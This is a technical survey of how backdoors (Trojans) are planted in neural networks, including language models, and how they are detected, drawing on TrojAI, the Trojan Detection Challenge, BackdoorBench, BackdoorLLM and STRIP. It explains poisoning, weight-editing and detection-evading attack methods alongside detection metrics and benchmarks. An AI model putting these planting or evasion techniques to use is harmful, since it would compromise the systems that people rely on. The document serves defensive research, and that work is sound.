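# Detecting Trojaned neural networks by combining evidence from inputs, activations and weights

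## What a Trojaned network is and where it leaves traces

A Trojaned neural network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose in advance, and then it does what the attacker wants. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a document or a colour cast over a photograph. Many papers say "backdoored" instead of "Trojaned". Ordinary testing rarely exposes the behaviour because the test data do not contain the trigger. Researchers therefore look for side effects in how the network's outputs change when someone alters its inputs, in the intermediate values it computes, and in its stored parameters. Combining these sources of evidence can reveal a Trojan that a detector relying on only one would miss.

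The problem arises because training a network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished network and adapt it. The *TrojAI* page, on the Trojan-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gives the example of a network that sorts people into soldiers and civilians but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The threat is still mostly confined to the laboratory. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, that hidden triggers have not yet been found in real-world use. Almost everything known about detection therefore comes from networks that researchers Trojaned themselves.

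### How a Trojan gets in

A classifier is a function $F_\Theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns one probability for each class. $\Theta$ stands for its parameters, mostly weights, of which there may be millions. The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function, and the numbers that come out are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the network's predictions lie from the correct labels $z_i$:

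$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

During training, a network learns whatever regularities in the examples lower the loss, whether or not they serve its intended purpose. Anyone who supplies some of the examples therefore also supplies some of the regularities.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed what this allows. They started from 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a small picture, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and labelled the results as speed-limit signs. Written as a formula, training on the mixture minimises two losses at once:

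$$\Theta^{adv} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \Big[ \sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{triggered}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(T(x_j)), z_t\big) \Big]$$

Here $T$ pastes the sticker onto an image and $z_t$ is the target label, "speed limit". The first sum keeps the network accurate on clean signs and the second installs the Trojan. An attacker who runs the training can choose the weight $\lambda$, while one who can only add examples to someone else's data controls the balance between the two sums through the number of poisoned examples.

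Both sums can be small at once because they cover different inputs. Networks Trojaned with a yellow square, bomb or flower sticker classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a Trojan. Gu and colleagues then photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it on it, and a Trojaned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

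The averages don't show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7% in the three Trojaned networks. A buyer who set only an overall accuracy target would have accepted at least two of them, though one who tested each class and knew what an untampered network scores might have become suspicious.

An attacker can plant a Trojan by poisoning a very small share of the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 examples to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, less than 0.01% of the total, and the Trojan worked more than 90% of the time. Their attacker did not know the network's design or the rest of the training data.

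An attacker can also insert a Trojan through fine-tuning, by downloading a public network, continuing its training on poisoned examples and uploading the result under a similar name. This is one of the threats Reese and colleagues designed their tests around. A Trojan can also survive fine-tuning by the victim. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a Trojaned US traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs, and its accuracy was then 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on Swedish signs with stickers.

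The attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which does this in large language models. It computes new values for selected weights from only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and it often reached success rates near 100%. Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a network's architecture, for instance in a modified activation function, but TrojAI excluded these backdoors because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design.

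### The main families of backdoor

The families below differ in what the trigger looks like or in how the attacker plants it, so one Trojan can belong to several. The last column lists where each attack should leave traces, judging from how the attack works, but a given detector may still find nothing there.

| Family | What the trigger looks like | Where a trace seems likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | A yellow square on a stop sign | Inputs: a small local change flips the class. Activations: some units respond only to the patch |
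| Blended image | A faint second picture or noise pattern mixed into the whole image | Activations; inputs, if the search may change every pixel |
| Image filter | A colour tone, such as sepia, over the whole photograph | Activations; inputs, if the search does not assume a compact patch |
| Clean-label | Any trigger, added in training only to examples whose labels stay correct | Inputs and activations of the finished network; a check of the training labels finds nothing |
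| Source-class-specific | A sticker that works on stop signs and does nothing on warning signs | Activations; inputs, if the test includes stop signs |
| Token or phrase | A rare word or a set phrase | Inputs and outputs: the phrase changes the answer, or the network completes it too readily |
| Concept-level | A topic, such as computer science, in any wording | Activations; there is no fixed string to reconstruct |
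| Weight-edited | Any trigger, written into selected layers without retraining | Weights, above all next to the original copy |

A blended trigger is a weighted average of the original input and a pattern. For sound, *MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) replaces a stretch of the recording $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$, where $t$ is a fixed noise pattern and $\alpha$ lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The result contains no obvious separate object. Filters are even less like a separate object, and Reese and colleagues note that they make the many detectors that search for a compact patch less effective.

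Clean-label attacks work without the mislabeled stop signs that would be an obvious clue in the training set. The attacker puts the sticker on real speed-limit signs and leaves their labels alone, and the network learns to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed-limit sign. The idea goes back at least to *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) applies it to pipelines that use generated images as extra training data.

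For source-class-specific triggers, the TrojAI team also put the trigger on images of other classes and kept their correct labels, which adds a third sum to the training objective. Without those images, a network may learn to label any sign with the sticker "speed limit". The added images force it to learn the combination of sticker and stop sign, so a detector that tries the sticker on warning signs finds nothing unusual.

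Text triggers can be easy to detect. One of the TrojAI phrases was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a network fine-tuned on it would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury". The team therefore turned to Trojans that change the meaning of the answer, such as a correct reply that drifts into an advertisement. Concept-level triggers don't need a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues summarise work in which attackers edited weights so that a topic activated the Trojan, which means the attack belongs in two rows of the table.

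Tests of defences have not kept up with this variety. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. The most common test attacks were still the fixed patch of BadNets and the blended image, both from 2017, and the newest of the five most common was from 2021. A defence's good results against patches are weak evidence that it would work against concept triggers.

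### Three evidence domains

Abad and colleagues group defences by whether they work on the samples given to the network, its internal features, or its parameters. These groups correspond to the three evidence domains of inputs (with the outputs they produce), activations and weights.

The traffic-sign network shows all three. One small sticker changes its output for almost any stop sign to another class. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer over clean and stickered images, in a version of the network that gave stickered signs random wrong labels, and found three groups of units that became active only when the sticker was present. These units depend on particular weights. When the attackers multiplied the units' incoming weights by 20 before the Swedish retraining, accuracy on stickered signs dropped from 61.6% to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs fell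 from 74.9% to 68.3%.

Traces are not always this clear. Gu and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could compare activations with and without it, which a defender usually can't do. Attackers can also try to suppress traces. Abad and colleagues give three examples from earlier work: Adap-Blend is hard to spot in activations but not in inputs, the reverse is true of WaNet, and Grond is hard to spot in inputs, activations and weights. The first two are the best argument for combining evidence, but Grond suggests that a combination of weak signals may still be weak.

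Networks without Trojans can also show signs that resemble traces of one. A badly trained network misclassifies some inputs consistently. Even a network with no Trojan can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to cause an error, and it may have natural vulnerabilities that a detector mistakes for Trojans. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme, even though they tried to make their networks accurate and robust enough to keep such cases apart.

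### Judging a network or judging an input

Model-level detection tests whether a whole network is Trojaned, ideally before anyone installs it in a car. The detector has to find signs of a trigger without an example of it. Input-level detection runs in the car and checks whether the current camera image contains a trigger. It can examine the real trigger, but only when the attack is already under way.

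The access they need varies more than the labels suggest:

- **Outputs only.** *DeBackdoor* (2025) judges a whole network by querying it, with a few clean samples and some generic templates for what triggers look like. At the input level, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, likewise need only outputs and a small clean set.
- **The network and clean data.** *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes trigger inversion, the search for an input change that acts like a trigger, as needing the model and a few correctly labelled samples. By the same account, two early activation methods, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, need the poisoned training set itself, which a buyer seldom has.
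- **Weights and reference models.** Weight analysis can run without any inputs. According to Reese and colleagues, though, it performs best on smaller networks and when the defender has a set of reference models, meaning networks known to be clean or Trojaned.
- **No data at all.** *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes neither clean samples nor knowledge of the attack. The defender queries the network's head, its final part, and reads the scores that come out. This does not require reading weights, but it does require a way to feed the head directly, which an online service would not normally offer.

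The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are unreliable here, so it is safer to ask exactly what the defender has. Rajabi and colleagues call a user with access to the weights white-box. Abad and colleagues also require access to the training data, and call a defender who has only the weights grey-box. *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio backdoors, uses "grey-box" in the same way.

### Two meanings of "multi-domain"

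In the phrase "multi-domain Trojan detection", "domain" usually means modality, the type of data a network handles. Gao and colleagues use the phrase for one test that works on images, text and audio, and Rajabi and colleagues use it for images, audio and graphs. A multi-domain detector in this sense may still rely on a single kind of evidence rather than combining several.

The other meaning of multi-domain, and the one that matters for combining evidence, is that a detector uses more than one of inputs, activations and weights. The two meanings are related, because a test that uses only outputs or weights is easier to apply across modalities than one built around pixels. Abad and colleagues found that 70% of the 20 defences tested on several modalities worked on parameters, against 44.3% of the 140 tested on a single one. In that larger group, the shares for inputs, features and parameters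 add up to 116.5%, so some defences must work on more than one of these. Methods that combine evidence domains therefore exist, but they seem to be a minority.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. It was 90.3% for the yellow square. The remaining measures describe the detector rather than the Trojan.

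The true positive rate is the share of Trojaned cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. A "case" is a network in model-level detection and an input in input-level detection. Gao and colleagues call the false positive rate the false rejection rate, and they report a false acceptance rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. Rajabi and colleagues calculate their $F_1$-score from the true positive and true negative rates instead of precision and recall, so it is not comparable with the standard $F_1$-score.

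Most detectors output a score, and their true and false positive rates depend on the threshold the user sets. ROC-AUC covers all thresholds by measuring the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random Trojaned case scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Cross-entropy loss instead treats the score as a stated probability $p$ that the case is Trojaned. With $y = 1$ for a Trojaned case and $y = 0$ for a clean one, the loss is

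$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Suppose the traffic-sign network is clean. A detector that outputs a 0.9 probability of a Trojan has a loss of $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, compared with $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ for an output of 0.5 and 0.11 for an output of 0.1. Confident errors can dominate the average loss. A detector that is right nine times out of ten has an average loss of about 0.33 if it always outputs 0.9 or 0.1. If it makes the same classifications but always outputs 0.999 or 0.001, its average loss rises to 0.69, the same as outputting 0.5 every time. Reese and colleagues saw teams clip their probabilities to avoid this penalty, and the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

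ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but someone deciding whether to install a network has to pick one. The fraction of alarms that are correct then depends heavily on the share of networks that are Trojaned. For a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 95% of alarms are correct if half of the networks it examines are Trojaned, but fewer than 2% are correct if one in a thousand is.

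## How Trojan detectors are tested

To measure any of these rates, researchers need networks they know to be clean or Trojaned, so they build their own. They choose which attacks to include, what share of the networks to Trojan and how much a detector's developers may see beforehand. Each choice can raise or lower a detector's score without any change to the detector.

### TrojAI: detectors run on hidden models

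The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests for TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluation team built 19,264 networks, about half of them Trojaned. Most detection rounds followed the same steps:

1. The evaluators trained clean and Trojaned networks for a task and set aside those that were not accurate enough.
2. They published some of the networks with labels, and the competing teams built their detectors on these reference models.
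3. They kept a test set on NIST's own machines. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and could submit one roughly every 12 hours. NIST ran it on a virtual machine without a network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard.
4. They held back a further group of networks, the holdout set. A team that adjusts its detector after every test score can gradually fit the test set without ever seeing it, and the holdout set showed how far this had gone.

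NIST withheld the test networks from the teams so that they couldn't study them by hand, because the evaluators wanted detectors that work unattended. This took a lot of extra work on software. For the official results, a container also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar networks.

Another 28,235 networks never entered the rounds, some because they missed the accuracy criteria and others because they were surplus. Filtering by accuracy makes the test easier than the task a buyer faces, because badly trained networks can look Trojaned. Public download sites don't filter every network this way, so detectors may raise more false alarms there.

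The table lists the detection rounds. Reese and colleagues describe triggers by task, not by round, so the last column applies to the whole task.

| Date | Task | Networks: public / test / holdout | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020 to Feb 2021 (rounds 1–4) | Classifying traffic signs | 1,000–1,104 / 100–288 / 100–288 | Coloured polygons; filters over the whole image |
| Mar 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 1,656 / 504 / 504 | Words and short phrases |
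| Apr 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 48 / 480 / 480 | Words and short phrases |
| May 2021 | Named entities in a text | 192 / 384 / 384 | Words and short phrases |
| Sep 2021 | Question answering | 120 / 360 / 360 | Words and short phrases |
| Jan 2022 (round 9) | Mixed text tasks | 210 / 420 / 420 | Words and short phrases |
| Aug 2022 | Object detection | 144 / 144 / 144 | Patches that delete, add, move or relabel an object's box |
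| Sep 2022 | Image classification | 288 / 216 / 216 | Polygons; filters |
| Dec 2022 to Dec 2024 | Six security sets, mostly malware | 48–384 / 48–462 / 48–462 | Altered file features, network packets or file sections |
| Feb 2023 | Object detection | 121 / 185 / 180 | As in Aug 2022 |
| Jul 2023 to Oct 2024 | Four reinforcement-learning tasks | 48–238 / 48–296 / 48–296 | Altered sensor values; patterns in the surroundings |
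| Aug 2023 | Question answering | 120 / 240 / none | Words and short phrases |
| Apr 2024 | Large language models | 12 / 12 / none | Phrases that call up a fixed response |
| Oct 2024 | Large language models | 11 / 136 / none | Phrases that change the meaning of the answer |

The triggers vary widely within a task. An image trigger might work only on one source class, only in a certain place in the picture or only in a certain colour, and one network could have up to four triggers. In one object-detection example, a patch on a zebra makes the network miss that zebra but still detect all the others. In one reinforcement-learning task, a program learns by trial and error to cross a grid without stepping into lava. A cross of five lava squares makes it step into one of them. Such a cross can also appear by chance in a clean game, so a detector can't find the trigger by looking for impossible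 inputs.

Several of the security rounds used clean-label attacks. The text rounds used only words and phrases as triggers, and Reese and colleagues never tried a text trigger that covers the whole input, as a colour filter covers a photograph.

NIST also designed the rounds as experiments. For the June 2020 round, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* supplied 1,000 public networks of three standard designs. The evaluators varied the trigger's size, the share of training images that carried it and the network's design. NIST found that none of the three correlated strongly with the detectors' cross-entropy loss, so Trojans with larger polygon triggers were not generally easier to detect. NIST later found that four networks in this set labelled as Trojaned contained no trigger. For round 3, NIST trained all 1,008 public networks on adversarial examples, which makes a clean network harder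 to fool and so harder to mistake for a Trojaned one.

### Why the metric changed and the training sets shrank

In the early rounds, cross-entropy loss rewarded teams for calibration as well as detection. Many detectors would have classified most networks correctly with a threshold of 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and teams spent much of their time correcting this.

A detector that gives every Trojaned network a Trojan probability of 0.4 and every clean one 0.1 separates the two groups perfectly, so its ROC-AUC is 1.0, but its average loss on a half-Trojaned test set is 0.51. A detector that always answers 0.9 or 0.1 and is wrong about a tenth of each group has a lower ROC-AUC, 0.90, but a better loss, 0.33. After the programme made ROC-AUC the main measure, the first detector would rank above the second. The leaderboard had already displayed ROC-AUC before the change,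 but teams had less reason to optimise it.

The evaluators deliberately cut the number of public reference models. In March 2021 the teams got 1,656 labelled sentiment networks. A month later they got 48 for the same task, while the test set stayed about the same size. In some later rounds they got one clean network and one Trojaned one. With more than a thousand examples, a team can train a classifier to recognise Trojaned networks from that particular source, an option that a buyer with one suspicious network doesn't have. Reese and colleagues wanted detectors that would adapt to a new kind of network from very little data.

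Progress is hard to judge from the leaderboards because the tasks became harder while the reference models became fewer, and either change could explain a lower score in a later round. The first language-model round also had only 12 test networks. If six of them were Trojaned, a single clean network that scored above all six would lower an otherwise perfect ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.83.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

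TrojAI's evaluators mostly made Trojans by ordinary data poisoning. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition about Trojans deliberately made hard to detect. The organisers fine-tuned clean networks to add a Trojan and penalised them for looking different from clean networks. They also trained each network to react only to the exact trigger and not to similar patterns.

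The competition used only two families of triggers, patches and blended images, on four image sets: handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of small photographs. The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them Trojaned, and participants received 1,000 of the 3,000 with labels. Participants could use the original training images, but they could not train more Trojaned networks for the detection and analysis tracks.

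| Track | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a network is Trojaned | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap of predicted and true area | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Build Trojans that evade detection | Highest ROC-AUC among three detectors; lower is better | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| Detect evasive Trojans (final round) | ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 0.603 |

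For the final round, the organisers built 1,000 digit-recognition networks using the method of one of the top three evasion teams. The evasion track's three detectors had scored at most 0.526 against that team's Trojans, barely better than guessing. In the final round, two teams separated the Trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that stronger detectors may still find Trojans that evade existing ones.

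That seems right for this setting, but the setting favoured the detectors. The networks were small, the organisers had announced both attack families, and the detection track provided 1,000 labelled examples. Labels alone don't explain the results, though, because one of the baselines, MNTD, also learns from labelled networks and reached only 0.634 in the detection track.

Exness, the team that won the detection track, reached an overlap of only 11.1% when it had to locate the trigger. A detector can evidently rank networks almost perfectly using information that reveals little about what the trigger looks like. Testing only trigger reconstruction would miss this ability, while relying on the detection score alone would overestimate how much the winners knew about the attack.

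### Suites that score repairs, prompts or whole models

Academic suites cover more attacks, but many measure something other than detection. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers and reports on 11,492 attack-defence pairings. The attacks include patches, blended and warped images, clean-label attacks and triggers that vary between images. Wu and colleagues classify only two of the 32 defences as deciding whether a network contains a backdoor. Most of the rest pick out poisoned samples or try to repair the network. The defender gets either a suspect network and a small set of clean images or the poisoned training data, but no collection of labelled networks.

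One of the main scores is the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence lowers the attack success rate by $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and clean accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$. Most defences score well against BadNets patches, but most score badly on all four datasets against the blended image, which is just as old. A test suite with many patches and few blended triggers would therefore overstate how well these defences work.

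*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers eight attacks on language models. Five poison training data, with triggers that range from a single word to a topic. The others edit weights, steer activations or plant a false reasoning step in the prompt. Tests on a wider range of models show that BadEdit, the weight-editing attack with reported success rates near 100%, is much less effective on some of them. On a sentiment task, it still succeeded 99.5% of the time on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but only 60.7% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Even without the trigger, Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer 48.1% of the time.

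Li and colleagues tested seven defences, but only against the five data-poisoning attacks, because they found no public defence code for the other types of attack. For six of the defences, they report the attack success rate and the fluency of the text after the defence is applied. The best, CleanGen, reduced the average success rate from 84.1% to 0.09% for triggers that force a refusal, but only from 96.1% to 42.2% for triggers that unlock harmful answers.

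Success rates of this second kind should be compared with the model's rate before it was Trojaned. Before it was Trojaned, Mistral 7B complied with 83% of harmful requests that contained trigger text, and afterwards it complied with 89% on average. A detector that misses such a model may be missing a very small change.

Some input-level tests also use material from BackdoorLLM. *LoRAScan* (2026) uses 75 of its adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished language model. The detector gets 40 clean prompts and then has to separate triggered prompts from an equal number of clean ones. This tests how well it protects a running model, but not how often it would flag a clean adapter, since all 75 adapters come from five Trojan attacks.

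Newer suites for testing model-level detection have a different mix of networks from TrojAI's. The main test in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* uses 4,850 Trojaned image classifiers and 426 clean ones. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses 5,124 Trojaned and 382 clean networks of 12 designs. Overall accuracy is almost meaningless here, because a program that labels every network Trojaned would score about 92% on the first set and 93% on the second. The false positive rate matters more, but it is measured on only a few hundred clean networks.

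*EntropyScan* (2026) tests a detector on 96 Trojaned and 96 clean models that process both images and text. Each clean model has a Trojaned twin trained with the same settings, and only the poisoned data differ. This is a good design because a detector can't succeed merely by detecting fine-tuning. The detector flagged 97.3% of the Trojaned models and none of the clean ones. With only 96 clean models, however, its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%, which is too high where Trojans are rare.

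| Suite | Backdoor families | What gets the score | What the defender has |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Patches, filters, source-class-specific, clean-label, words and phrases | Whole networks | 11 to 1,656 labelled networks in the detection rounds |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Patches and blended images, made evasive | Whole networks | 1,000 labelled networks in the detection track; training images |
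| BackdoorBench | Patches, blended and warped images, clean-label, image-specific triggers | Mostly the network after repair | The suspect network and some clean images, or the poisoned training data |
| BackdoorLLM | Words, phrases, topics, weight edits, steered activations, poisoned prompts | Mostly the model's answers after a defence | One Trojaned model; no labelled collection |
| *LoRAScan* | The five data-poisoning attacks of BackdoorLLM | Single prompts | 40 clean prompts |

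### How the test favours one kind of evidence

The choice of attacks probably has the largest effect on test results. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten image attacks left in inputs, activations and parameters. Patches and blended images left large traces in activations and parameters. Attacks designed to blend in with clean activations left small traces in activations and moderate ones in inputs and parameters. Clean-label attacks left small traces in parameters and large ones in inputs. Patches and blended images are the most common test attacks in the literature, and methods that analyze activations or weights will look strong on a suite that contains only these. If half of them were replaced with clean-label attacks, weight analysis should look much weaker, with no change in the method.

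These measurements show what evidence exists, but a detector may not find it. Tajalli and colleagues knew the trigger, and some of their parameter measures record how strongly a unit responds to it. Their input measures record how much the trigger changes an image, which matters to someone who inspects images. But a search for triggers often looks for a small change that flips the output, so it is well suited to finding a small sticker.

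Abad and colleagues listed Grond as hard to spot in all three domains. Tajalli and colleagues confirm that it leaves small traces in the parameters, but they place it in the clean-label group, whose triggers change the image a lot according to the input measures. Combined evidence may therefore work better against Grond than it first seemed.

Averages can hide the same effect within a single round. When the TrojAI evaluators tested existing detectors on Trojaned classifiers of Android apps, the best one reached an ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one method of choosing the trigger. In the *EntropyScan* tests, *EntropyScan* caught about 95% of the models attacked with ShadowCast, while a rival method called AC caught none. AC's average therefore depends on how many ShadowCast models the test includes.

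A detector's results depend on the networks it is tested on as well as the attacks. Triggers are easier to search for in images than in text, because a detector can follow gradients from an image classifier's output back to individual pixels, while words can't change by small amounts. TrojAI's early image rounds therefore suited such searches. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was better suited to networks fine-tuned from a known original, and trigger inversion to networks trained from scratch.

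Network design also affects how attacks rank by the traces they leave in activations. Tajalli and colleagues ranked attacks this way on different networks and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings for two convolutional networks agreed fairly well, at 0.73. Those for a convolutional network and a vision transformer agreed only at 0.35, partly because some attacks worked poorly on the transformer.

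The suites' scores can't be combined into one ranking, even for the same defence on the same network. TrojAI's repair rounds score defences by fidelity, which is the share of the attack success rate that a defence removes multiplied by the share of accuracy that it keeps. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.87 and its DER is 0.94. A defence that does nothing has a fidelity of 0 and a DER of 0.5. A perfect detector that repairs nothing would also have a DER of 0.5, although its ROC-AUC is 1.0.

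A fair comparison of detectors requires testing them on the same networks with the same information. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* comes close, running rival methods on a shared subset of 232 clean and 1,350 Trojaned networks. The rivals' thresholds were tuned partly on another 65 clean and 970 Trojaned networks from the same benchmark, which favors them because someone buying a network would rarely have such a collection.

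## Evidence from perturbing a single input

A trigger that works on any input has to outweigh everything else in the input. If a Trojaned traffic-sign network classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, damaging the rest of the photograph should not change the classification. Enough damage to a clean photograph will change its classification, because nothing in it has comparable influence. An input-level detector can therefore perturb an incoming input and measure how much the output changes. Triggers that work every time on every input leave the strongest signal.

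### STRIP: blending an input with clean ones

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the idea on handwritten digits. They stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training images and labelled those images "7". The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. They then blended a clean 8 with images of other digits, and the network's prediction varied with the digit added. When they stamped the same 8 with the square and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time.

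STRIP turns this into a score. It makes $N$ blended copies of the incoming input, each with a different clean image, and measures how unsure the network is about each copy. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives class $i$ on copy $n$, the score is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy of one prediction. It is 0 bits when the network puts all its probability on one class, 1 bit when it splits its probability evenly between two classes, and 3.32 bits when it splits it evenly among ten. STRIP flags an input whose average entropy is low.

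Gao and colleagues say the test checks whether the predicted classes vary, but $H$ averages the network's uncertainty about each copy separately. If the network classified four copies of a clean 8 as a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, each with probability 1, $H$ would be zero and STRIP would flag the 8, even though all four predictions differ. The score works because a network's predictions for blended images are usually uncertain. A network that is overconfident on strange images would probably cause more false alarms.

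To set the threshold, the user computes $H$ for clean inputs, fits a normal distribution to the values and chooses an acceptable false positive rate. In one Trojaned network, clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at about $0.97 - 2.33 \times 0.30 = 0.27$. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below $10^{-8}$, so STRIP detected all of them.

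STRIP did worse on digits, missing 1.85% of those stamped with the square at a false positive rate of 1%. Gao and colleagues write that this setting always kept misses below 1%, which is true of the average over their tests but not of this one. The normal distribution also fails as a model of entropy at the extreme. For a false positive rate of 0.05%, the fitted threshold on this network is negative, and since entropy can't be negative, STRIP would never flag anything.

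The size of the trigger has little effect on STRIP. It separated triggered images from clean ones without error even when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image, which defeats many searches for a compact patch. However, STRIP requires extra computation. For a traffic-sign network, ten perturbed copies per image were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that classification takes, so each image took about 2.3 times as long unless the user ran the copies in parallel.

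### Where blending fails

Source-class-specific triggers undermine STRIP's assumption that a trigger works regardless of the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a trigger that made it classify images from seven classes, from aeroplanes to frogs, as "horse". The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. This Trojan needs both the trigger and an object from one of the seven classes, so blending in a ship can disrupt it even when the trigger survives. The entropies of clean and triggered images still followed different distributions, but a user without triggered examples wouldn't know where to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP is ineffective against such triggers.

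Blending can also destroy the trigger. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a different detector, shows that in some Trojaned networks that classify traffic signs and clothing, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap so much that no threshold separates them. If the trigger lies over the main part of the image, the network may no longer recognise it after blending, and a triggered image can have a higher entropy than a clean one.

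An attacker who knows about STRIP can train against it. Gao and colleagues tried this by adding ten blended copies of every poisoned image to the training set, each with a random label. The Trojan still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images now had similar entropies. But the entropies of clean images had risen from about 1 bit to more than 3, close to the maximum, so a user setting the threshold would have noticed that they were unusually high. Gao and colleagues tested only this version of the attack, and one that randomised fewer labels might be harder to notice.

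### The same test on text and sound

STRIP's entropy formula does not refer to pixels, so applying the method to another modality only requires changing how the input is perturbed. Gao and colleagues extended it to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA.

For images, they showed that the blended pictures can come from an unrelated collection, such as traffic signs for a network that classifies animals and vehicles. For audio, they added another recording to the incoming one. Text can't be blended, so they replaced a random 70% of the words with words from another text. They chose replacements with high TF-IDF scores, meaning words that are frequent in one text and rare in others, because distinctive words disturb the meaning more.

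For film reviews, which have only two classes, STRIP-ViTA can take the replacement words from the class opposite to the network's initial prediction. This makes a clean review more likely to change class. At a false positive rate of 3%, this choice of words reduced the share of triggered reviews that STRIP-ViTA missed from 10.3% to 2.05%.

| Task and network | How the copies differ | Missed at 3% false positives | Missed at 1% |
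|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and traffic signs, ResNet44 | Blended with other images | 0% | 0% |
| Public Trojaned network, LeNet | Blended with other images | 7.3% | not reported |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 70% of words replaced, from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 70% of words replaced | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional | 70% of words replaced | 0.15% | 6.1% |
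| Spoken digits, convolutional on the waveform | Another recording added | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on the spectrogram | Another recording added | 5.45% | 7.75% |

The audio rows exclude triggered recordings that did not activate the Trojan. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one element at a time.

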